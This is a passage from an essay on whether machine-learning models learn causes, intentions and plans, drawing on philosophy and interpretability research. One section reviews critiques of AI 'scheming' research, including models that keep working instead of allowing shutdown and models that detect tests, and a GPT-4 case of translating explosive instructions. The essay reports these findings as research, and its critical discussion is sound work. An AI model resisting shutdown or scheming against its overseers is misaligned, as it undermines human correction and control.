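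The engineer can infer less from an imperfect agent's choices. If X controls Y and the agent may earn up to 0.1 points less than the best bet, it could switch anywhere between 0.225 and 0.275. The engineer would put p between about 0.73 and 0.89, which still rules out 0.5. But if the agent may earn up to 0.25 points less, it could switch at 0.31 under either wiring, and she could not tell the two wirings apart. Richens and Everitt show that the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small, and that the model may miss weak causal connections.

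### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires an environment made up of variables that affect one another. These variables must include every common cause, such as a hidden timer that drives both lights, but the agent need not be able to observe them all. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's choice must not affect anything else that determines the payoff. A bet on the lights, for example, doesn't change them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose choices do have such effects. The theorem also has exceptions, but only in environments where the numbers happen to balance exactly.

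Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what change has occurred. This makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told about the change would need at least the same knowledge.

The most demanding condition is that the agent must do well after interventions on any of the variables, and after any random mixture of these interventions. An agent that can do this has answered many questions about what would happen if someone changed something, so it makes sense that its choices contain causal information. The more surprising result is that choices about a single payoff are enough to recover the relations among all the variables that affect it.

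The theorem also uses "learned" in a weak sense. A printed table listing the best bet for every value of q would meet the condition, although nothing in the table represents a wire. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract a readable causal model from any sufficiently robust system, so that people could understand every competent system. But the engineer could extract one only because she knew which variables mattered, how the points worked and what each intervention did, and nobody has a comparable list for lung scans.

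### Why familiar tests reveal so little

The theorem does not apply to a predictor tested only under familiar conditions. As long as nobody touches the panel, the best bet on Y is the same under both wirings. An agent could bet perfectly for years, and nobody could tell from its bets which light controls the other. The lung classifier's results are limited in the same way, because the withheld scans came from the same hospital as its training scans.

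The proof also implies that if the training data fit both wirings, no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention. Researchers could work out the right wiring from such an agent's bets, and the data do not contain that information. The builders have to add assumptions or data from changed conditions. Richens and Everitt point out that even unlabelled data can help. If a disease causes shadows on scans, a hospital where the disease is more common will have more scans with shadows, and researchers can notice this before anyone has made a diagnosis.

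### New goals in the same world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, also proved a similar theorem for agents that must pursue new goals while their environment stays the same. Such an agent can see the complete state of its environment, and each of its actions leads to other states with fixed probabilities. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. A competent robot attempts the repair only if that is more likely to work, so its choice is evidence of which option has the better odds.

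By setting an agent many either-or goals of this kind, an investigator can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest share by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Suppose P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as a perfect one. If it can handle 51 subgoals, the estimate is within about 0.14 of the truth, and if it can handle 5,001, within about 0.014. An agent that often fails must therefore still have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue very long plans. In simulations with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they also proved that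 an agent can be perfect at getting immediate results without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent only partly observes, and shows that the theorem also holds for less general agents.

These theorems are relevant to an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot become general without learning a model of the world, however it is trained. Brooks could reply that they have shown only that an outsider can work out a model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

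Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose a button in the basement turns on both lights, X and Y. An agent that knows this can turn on either light, or both, without knowing whether the current reaches Y through X. It needs to know that only if someone might cut the wire between them.

### Representing, using and stating a cause

People who say that a network has learned a cause may mean that it represents the cause, that it uses the cause in its predictions, or that it can state the cause. A network represents a cause if some internal state carries information about it and could be wrong about it. It uses the cause if changing that state changes the prediction in the appropriate way. To state the cause, it must produce a sentence or a formula.

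People can use a pattern, describe it or apply it to a new case without being able to do all three. A child who catches a ball uses the way gravity bends its path, but can't describe gravity. A student may recite the law of gravitation and not know how to apply it to the Moon.

Researchers have found a network that represents and uses the process behind its data. Richens and Everitt describe work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The network's internal activity came to represent the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that board was unlike those in the training games.

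### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also gives the effect of changes. For example, moving a planet twice as far from the Sun would reduce the force to a quarter.

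Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get from Kepler's description of planetary motion to Newton's explanation of it. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet would stay where it was.

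The researchers then trained the same network a little further to predict forces. They gave it the true force for 1% of the observations of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find one that fit its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance.

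The task was possible, because the same search found Newton's law in all five samples when Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies answers from the most similar known cases. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, in case the star's much greater mass had hidden the law, but the network did no better.

They found a similar result with Othello. Networks that almost always predicted legal moves often got the board wrong when trained to reproduce it, but the wrong boards tended to allow the same next moves as the right ones. This suggests that the networks kept mainly what they needed to predict the next move. The result is compatible with the work of Li and colleagues, because a network can use a representation of the board for one task and fail to carry it over to another.

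### Whether the test hid the answer

Further training changes a network, so it may destroy what the researchers are looking for. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment and found that during the extra training, the network discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and came to rely on constant ones, such as mass. That may well be why distance was missing from most of the formulas. When Internò and colleagues used a simple linear probe to read the internal activity of the unaltered network, they recovered the inverse-square relation between force and distance. The correlation was above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after further training.

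This is good evidence that the original network contained more physics than its answers suggested. But a probe can find information that a network doesn't use, and Vafa and colleagues chose their test partly for that reason. Their experiment still shows that the network did not apply Newton's law to a closely related task after ordinary further training, a common way to adapt such networks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data was presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build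 up.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for quantities describing the force and the ellipse, and scored the probes on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

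| Positions the network could see | Fit for the force | Fit for the ellipse | Error in long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Smaller |

So the network that had learned more about the force made worse predictions. Someone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked Kepler's method and learned nothing about forces.

This experiment was easier than the original because Liu and colleagues used the same central mass for every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the mass of the star, which nobody can work out from two positions. Liu and colleagues also chose to use two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's mechanics, and they knew which quantities to probe for. They acknowledge that their network does not produce an explicit law. Vafa never ruled out that networks could get from predictions to laws,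 and in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* he described the team's question as "have they done it so far?"

### Building in part of the answer

Three years earlier, a network had led researchers to Newton's law of gravitation because they had designed it for that purpose. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculated an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, equal and opposite for the two bodies. It then added up the interactions acting on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body to get its acceleration.

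After training the network, the researchers searched for a formula that matched the interactions and found Newton's law of gravitation. The adjustable numbers played the role of masses, and when the researchers refitted them using the formula, they almost exactly matched the true masses. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did.

The design already contained Newton's second and third laws of motion, under which acceleration is force divided by mass and every force has an equal and opposite partner. The remaining task was to find how the force depends on mass and distance. The result is still impressive because nobody gave the network the masses. It also fits Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out". The researchers couldn't experiment on Saturn, but once they had assumed that bodies act on one another in pairs, they could learn how from observations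 alone.

### Causes that language models have read about

Language models differ from the orbit network because their training text is full of causal claims, such as those in physics textbooks, reports of randomised trials and warnings on cigarette packets. A language model can therefore answer correctly that giving up smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer without any data on smokers. This is consistent with the theorem that observations almost never determine the effects of interventions, because the people who wrote the text had already done the experiments or supplied the causal assumptions.

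Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that correct answers to causal questions do not make language models causal. They suggest that a model succeeds when its training text contains correlations between causal facts. For example, "smoking" and "causes" often appear near "lung cancer", so a model can learn to complete that sentence like any other. On this view, the model recites causal knowledge as a parrot would, and their tests suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly.

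The objection is right that a language model gets its causal knowledge from text, but most people learned about smoking in the same way. A teenager who has read that smoking causes cancer can know it without ever having seen a medical study. Unlike a parrot repeating the sentence, the teenager can also work out that a drug that only removes the stains from smokers' fingers won't protect their lungs. A fair test of a language model would require it to combine causal facts in ways that its training text does not already contain.

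High scores on tests about familiar causes are hard to interpret. A model that has read about thousands of diseases could do well on questions about disease either by reasoning about causes or by recalling what it read. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models had achieved the best results on some benchmarks of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes.

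In a small 2025 test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The models had to fill in the other values without being told that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although models like these can state Newton's law when asked. The test used only five solar systems and unlabelled numbers, so it is weak evidence about what the models could do with a better description of the problem. But it does show that a model that can state a law may still fail to recognise a case of it.

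Models that can act can also learn about causes by trying things out. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) compared 517 people with five leading reasoning models. They explored small simulated environments without any reward, then were given tasks in modified versions. The people did better in every environment and on every type of task, and their scores were close to the best possible. The wording of the instructions affected the models' results, but the gap remained large with every wording tried. Models have improved quickly since 2025, so the gap may now be smaller. The people also used a larger share of their actions to reset the environment, which allowed them to repeat the same steps with one change and see what difference it made.

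## Whether intention applies to predicting systems, and to the people they predict

The people who reset the simulated environments did so to find something out. The models could reset them too, but it is harder to say whether they had that purpose. To intend an outcome is to act because one aims to bring it about. Philosophers disagree about what this requires, and so about whether a machine could intend anything.

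### Reasons, causes and plans

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional acts as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason. A man who says he knocked over a cup because a loud noise startled him has given only a cause. In Anscombe's main example, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the supply. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the tank, and fills the tank to kill the people in the house. He intends what he is doing under each of these descriptions. His arm also casts a moving shadow on some rocks, but he isn't moving it to make the shadow.

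Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that reasons are causes. A reason combines a desire with a belief, such as wanting to be warm and believing that closing the window will help. People can have one reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. Suppose a man visits his rich aunt because he is fond of her, though he also hopes for an inheritance. Davidson held that fondness is the man's reason for going because it caused the visit.

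But a desire can cause an act without making it intentional. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a companion hanging from his rope. The thought of letting go upsets him so much that his grip loosens and the companion falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not let go intentionally.

In the 1980s, Michael Bratman thought of intentions as plans. Someone can want to be in both Boston and Rome on the same Tuesday, but once she intends to be in Boston, she has decided where she will be. She now has to work out how to get there, and she has a reason to turn down an invitation to Rome without weighing the choice again.

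The lung classifier fits none of these accounts. Edges or scanner names can explain why it gave a scan 90%, but only as causes. Nothing in the network obviously acts as a desire. The classifier also treats each scan separately, so no earlier choice constrains a later one. A language model is a less clear case because it writes a text piece by piece, and an early choice could shape what follows.

### Treating a system as if it had aims

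Daniel Dennett, who proposed the test for real patterns, offered a much less demanding account, in which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them is a reliable way to predict it. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win, and asking what a good player would do, than by working from its code or the physics of its chips. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance.

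Dennett argued that without the intentional stance, we would lose nearly all our ability to predict a chess program. We could also say that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to, but that wouldn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. He used this contrast to answer the objection that his account attributes desires too readily. The lung classifier is more like the lectern. If it wanted to find cancer, it would ignore the scanner's name in the corner of the image. An engineer who knows about its training data can predict its mistakes better than someone who assumes it has that aim.

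The stance can also leave a system's aim undecided. Suppose a program chooses posts for the users of a social network, and they click on exactly the posts they enjoy. An observer would predict the same choices whether the program aimed at enjoyment or at clicks. To tell the aims apart, the observer has to ask what the program would do if its choice no longer affected one of these outcomes.

### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

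*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its act if some other act would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

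In symbols, let a be the act, a′ an alternative, O the outcome and U the value the agent expects. The condition is

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as a would have made it)

Testing outcomes one at a time can miss what a person intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a restaurant table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so neither death would count as intended if tested alone. Their definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason for the act if they were going to happen anyway. Here that set contains both deaths. If Louis wanted only Rufus dead, it would exclude Sibella's death, which would be a side effect.

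The result also depends on which alternatives the agent is comparing. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, since he would have had the money either way. This matches how people talk, since "Why did you take the job?" and "Why did you take *that* job?" can have different answers.

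Now suppose a company trains a recommender to get clicks. Users click on 30% of the provocative posts it shows them and 20% of the calm ones, and the provocative posts make them angry. The recommender shows provocative posts. These invented figures show how the test would work:

| What will happen whichever post it shows | Clicks on a provocative post | Clicks on a calm post, if anger causes clicks | Clicks on a calm post, if anger is a by-product |
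|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is certain | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| The user will click | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The user will be angry | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The recommender intends the clicks, because a provocative post would have no advantage if users were going to click anyway. Whether it also intends the anger depends on why people click. If anger makes them click, an already angry user is just as likely to click on a calm post, so the recommender intends the anger as a means to clicks. Ward and colleagues compare such means to the beans that a robot has to collect before it can make coffee. If people click because of the bold headlines and also get angry, the anger is an unintended side effect. In their example of a side effect, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Records of clicks and moods could look the same in both cases, so the company would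 need an experiment to tell them apart. The company could be to blame for the anger in either case.

Ward and colleagues also fix a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about a particular result. A recommender rewarded for viewing time scores highest when users fall asleep with the app running and the videos play on, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. By the earlier definition, it intends the viewing by sleepers and not the viewing it does cause. The new definition corrects both errors, because under it an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

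It is also hard to say what the agent is. A trained recommender that only ranks posts by their predicted clicks cannot detect that clicks have become certain, so it would keep showing provocative posts. If engineers retrained it on users who clicked on everything, it would stop favouring provocative posts. The aim of getting clicks therefore belongs more clearly to the training process, and to the people who run it, than to the finished model.

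### Testing machines by changing the outcome

Nobody can look up what a network believes or values, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test. An observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice after any change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

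They apply it to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, the program carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running right. A program that had trained with coins in many places changed course. Anyone who watched both programs only on the original levels would have attributed the same aim to them.

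The results for the language model GPT-4 are harder to interpret. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 urged them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending to get the user medical help. But GPT-4 also translated some French instructions for making an explosive, and refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have connected the text with explosives until the user named one, or that the name led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. A sentence added to a conversation to guarantee one outcome can easily change something else too.

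A thermostat also passes the behavioural test, because it turns off the heating if the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The definition is more useful for identifying which outcome a system is directed at than for deciding whether the system has intentions in Anscombe's or Bratman's sense.

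### A rhyme chosen in advance

A plan in Bratman's sense should appear in a language model as a state that settles a later choice and shapes the steps towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something like this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, rather than only when it reached the rhyme.

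They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a different line, which ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature from another poem, the model wrote lines that ended in "green". The change worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the original line. The model used "like" because it led to a comparison with a rabbit, which is close to what people mean by doing one thing in order to do another.

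Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tools may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan. The evidence also comes from a single model that outsiders can't inspect, so other researchers have looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it both to produce a particular later word and to prepare for that word. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model must choose "an" over "a" before it produces "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably produced "an" in such sentences. Switching off its features for words like "accountant" made it worse at this, and strengthening such features improved the medium-sized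 models. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more generous in *What's the Plan?*, concluding from tests of 23 models that planning is universal in those with at least a billion parameters. They removed the last word from second lines that the models had written and asked for a replacement without showing the first line. The replacements belonged to the intended rhyme family more often than chance would explain, so the earlier words had been leading up to that rhyme. The researchers also changed the rhyme, and some of the words before it, by altering the models' activity at the end of the first line.

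Part of this disagreement is about where the rhyme comes from. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme much, at best 63% of the time. The others, including a model with 70 billion parameters, relied on the last word of the first line throughout. A model that uses "grab it" only when it reaches the end of the next line can rhyme without planning. Maar and colleagues' evidence about the earlier words is therefore more informative about planning than their success in changing the rhyme.

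Small models seem to improvise more. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task that Claude 3.5 Haiku had solved by planning. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin tried to plant a rhyme at the line break in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of 720 attempts, the planted word became the first word of the new line 703 times, and the rhyme at the end did not change. In Jacopin's view, this limits the Anthropic result but does not refute it, because the models were far smaller and the tools may miss features that represent a plan.

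There is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme in advance, but language models vary widely. The selection partly meets Bratman's account of intention, since it settles how the line will end and constrains how the model gets there, though only for that line. It fits Anscombe's account less well, because she thought that people normally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it adds numbers, so if asked why it wrote "like", it might give a sensible answer that had nothing to do with the features for "rabbit".

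### Apes, actors and desserts

Most claims about what AI systems want are based on what the systems write and do, not on an examination of their internal workings. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A scheming system would covertly pursue aims that conflict with those of the people in charge of it. In the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange.

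Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theories and exaggerated descriptions. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to let itself be shut down. A model that sometimes carries on working may be responding inconsistently to conflicting prompts, as it might if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better. The dessert case wouldn't alarm anyone, because it doesn't sound like an attempt to survive. Summerfield and colleagues also question reports that models "know" when someone is testing them, which rest on models' ability to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. This ability doesn't show that a model knows whether it is being tested, just as a network that can tell indoor photographs from outdoor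 ones doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly may be gentle offstage, so the performance is poor evidence of what the actor wants. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's lasting character from one elaborate scenario. It is less reassuring about what a model will do, because a model with access to a company's email sends real messages whatever part it is playing. The researchers don't deny that AI systems may scheme, and they ask for better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

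The test with fixed outcomes could supply some of the missing controls. Researchers could tell the model in the shutdown experiment that another program will finish the problems. If the model then shut down promptly, it had probably been carrying on to get the problems finished. If it still carried on, they could check whether it had another aim or had simply failed to follow the instruction.

### Attitudes from the outside and from the inside

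Some philosophers think that a wide enough variety of such behaviour would settle whether models have aims. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that new names are a problem for the idea that a language model is like a photocopier, which passes on meanings that people have already given to words. If a model invents a character and gives her a new name, no earlier writer can have settled whom the name refers to. One simple explanation is that the model intends it to refer to that character. Interpretationists can accept this, because they hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if these explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that, on this view, even very simple creatures could have intentions, and consciousness is not required.

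Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for representing the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act. The experiments on rhymes and shutdown fit this view, since they give better evidence of what a model represents than of any aim it keeps across situations. An interpretationist can also accept the comparison with an actor, since a good interpretation has to fit what the actor does offstage too. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, suggests a test that is easier to apply than asking whether a model understands. People ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it, so a model that really converses should also have a reason for what it writes.

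Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look for such reasons inside the system by building a "thought log", a running list of what the system believes, aims at and suspects. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Finding which concepts are active would not be enough, because a system in which "war" is active might believe that a war has started or might be trying to start one.

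Like Geiger and colleagues, Chalmers considers both the information an internal state carries and how the system uses it. Ma and Rui's results show why a log would need both, because a log based on probes alone would record plans that most of the large models they tested do not use.

The tools are still far from producing such a log, partly because probes miss whatever nobody thought to look for. An experiment that Chalmers discusses illustrates another difficulty. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But when asked about Rome's tower, the model did not name the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would make both connections. Chalmers expects the programme to take decades. He also prefers words such as "goal" and "model", which apply even to a thermostat, so that researchers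 can record a system's aims without first agreeing on whether it has a mind.

### Ten million human choices

People have intentions, but a model can predict what they do without any reference to those intentions. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the same name, made by training Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, a little further on written records of 160 psychological experiments. More than 60,000 people made over ten million choices in those experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

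Centaur predicted the choices of people whose records were not in its training data. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with about 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for each kind of task. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story, for example from spaceships to flying carpets, and on some new kinds of task. After the extra training, its internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely.

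Binz and colleagues saw Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), this hope assumes that a model that reproduces people's behaviour probably shares some of the mechanisms behind it. Critics reject that assumption. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition. A model that works the way people do should also fail where people fail, but in "Centaur: A model without a theory", Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven.

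Another criticism concerns the reasons for people's choices, which in an experiment depend partly on the instructions. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions with an order to give a fixed answer, and found that Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It seems to have relied on regularities in the choices themselves. That works well while the task stays the same, but a person would have noticed the new order and obeyed it.

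Centaur can still help psychologists to find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues used another language model to describe people's strategy. According to its description, people counted the good ratings and used the best expert's opinion only to break ties. The researchers then used Centaur to find choices that it predicted and this rule did not. In these cases, people had sided with the best expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed both the number of good ratings and the best expert's opinion predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and it explains them in a way that anyone can understand.

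### Predicting an act and knowing the reason for it

Suppose a hospital's model predicts from a patient's record that she has a 90% chance of missing her next appointment, and she does miss it. The prediction was good, but it does not explain why she stayed at home. She may not have been able to afford the bus, or she may have been afraid of what the scan would show. The hospital could send her a ticket in the first case and ask a nurse to ring her in the second, but neither remedy would help much with the other problem. If Davidson is right that reasons are causes, we should not expect an accurate prediction to reveal her reason, because predicting an outcome does not establish what caused it.

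Anscombe would say that the model's prediction also leaves out what the patient saw in staying at home. A reason shows this, so other people can assess it. The nurse can tell her that the scan is painless or that early treatment usually works, and she may change her mind because what the nurse says is true. If the hospital relied on the model instead, it could find out which message brings in the most patients, but judged by attendance alone, a frightening lie might work better than the truth.

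The philosopher P. F. Strawson described a similar difference in 1962. People usually respond to one another with gratitude, resentment and argument, all of which treat the other person as someone who acts for reasons. They can also take what he called the objective attitude, and regard a person as something to manage, treat or train. This attitude is sometimes right, as with someone in a delirium. A hospital that always took it would miss its patients' own explanations, including any good reasons for staying away.

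Patterns can, however, help explain people's behaviour, because people are often wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position could have mattered. An observer who knew only about the pattern would have understood the choice better than the shoppers did. Similarly, a patient who says she forgot her appointment may have missed it because she was frightened, and even she could learn this from a record of which appointments she tends to forget.

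But someone who is still deciding what to do cannot substitute a pattern for a reason. Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick", which is normally a prediction, with "I am going to take a walk", which normally expresses an intention. The patient could look at her own record and agree that people like her usually miss their appointments. This might be a good reason to set an alarm, but not to stay at home. If she decides the scan is worth having, asks a neighbour for a lift and turns up, the model may still have been right about patients with records like hers.

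## What it would mean for a pattern to be inexpressible

If a patient says she stayed at home because the scan frightens her, a nurse can answer her. Nobody can discuss the lung classifier's pattern in this way until somebody puts it into words. People often call such patterns inexpressible. They may mean that nobody has a word for the pattern yet, or that a full statement of it would be too long to keep in mind. They may also mean that people can learn it only by practice, as they learn to ride a bicycle, or that it can't be translated into any human language, even in principle. A pattern can be inexpressible in one of these senses and not in the others.

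### Patterns without a name

People can usually make up a word when they lack one. When Wilhelm Röntgen discovered a new kind of radiation in 1895, he called it X-rays because he did not know what it was, and physicists could then investigate it under that name. Radiologists could likewise name the scanner's halo if they had no word for it.

A name helps only if people can tell what it applies to. Suppose a network that reads medical scans uses a feature that matches no familiar concept, and researchers call it "F-201". Doctors gain a concept if they learn to recognise the feature in new scans. But if only the network can detect it, "F-201" just means "whatever makes this part of the network active".

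### Twenty switches

A light controlled by 20 switches could be on only when an odd number of them are up. This rule takes one sentence to state, but if all 1,048,576 combinations of switch positions are equally common, a person who can see only 19 of the switches does no better than a coin toss at guessing whether the light is on. An investigator with unlimited data could check every switch, every pair and every larger group of up to 19, and find no connection with the light.

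The pattern is also easy to find for someone who knows what kind of pattern to look for. Suppose an investigator suspects that the light depends on whether an odd number of switches is up in some group, but does not know which group. There are over a million possible groups. Each complete record of the switches and the light rules out about half of those that remain, so about 22 random records are enough on average to identify the right one.

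Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the 1,048,576 combinations, writes the results in a table, and wires the light to follow it. Almost certainly, no statement of this rule is much shorter than the table itself. Each entry takes one bit, and the possible tables outnumber the messages more than ten bits shorter by over a thousand to one. So whatever code people agree on in advance, fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Printed as ones and zeros, with 3,000 to a page, the table would fill about 350 pages.

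Anyone with the book could look up what the light would do, but there would be nothing in it to understand, because no entry depends on any other. Someone who had read every entry but one would still have only an even chance of guessing the last. A network trained on a sample of the table could memorise the combinations it had seen, but would be right only about half the time on the rest.

Since the lung classifier does well on new scans, it must have found some regularity that a table of coin tosses lacks. The difficult patterns therefore lie between the two towers. They are regular enough for a network to learn from examples, but may be too long for a person to learn. English spelling is a mild case. It has some rules and thousands of exceptions, and people master it after years at school. But someone who learned ten exceptions a day for 80 years would know only about 292,000, so they could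 not learn a pattern with 20 million.

### Short rules with long consequences

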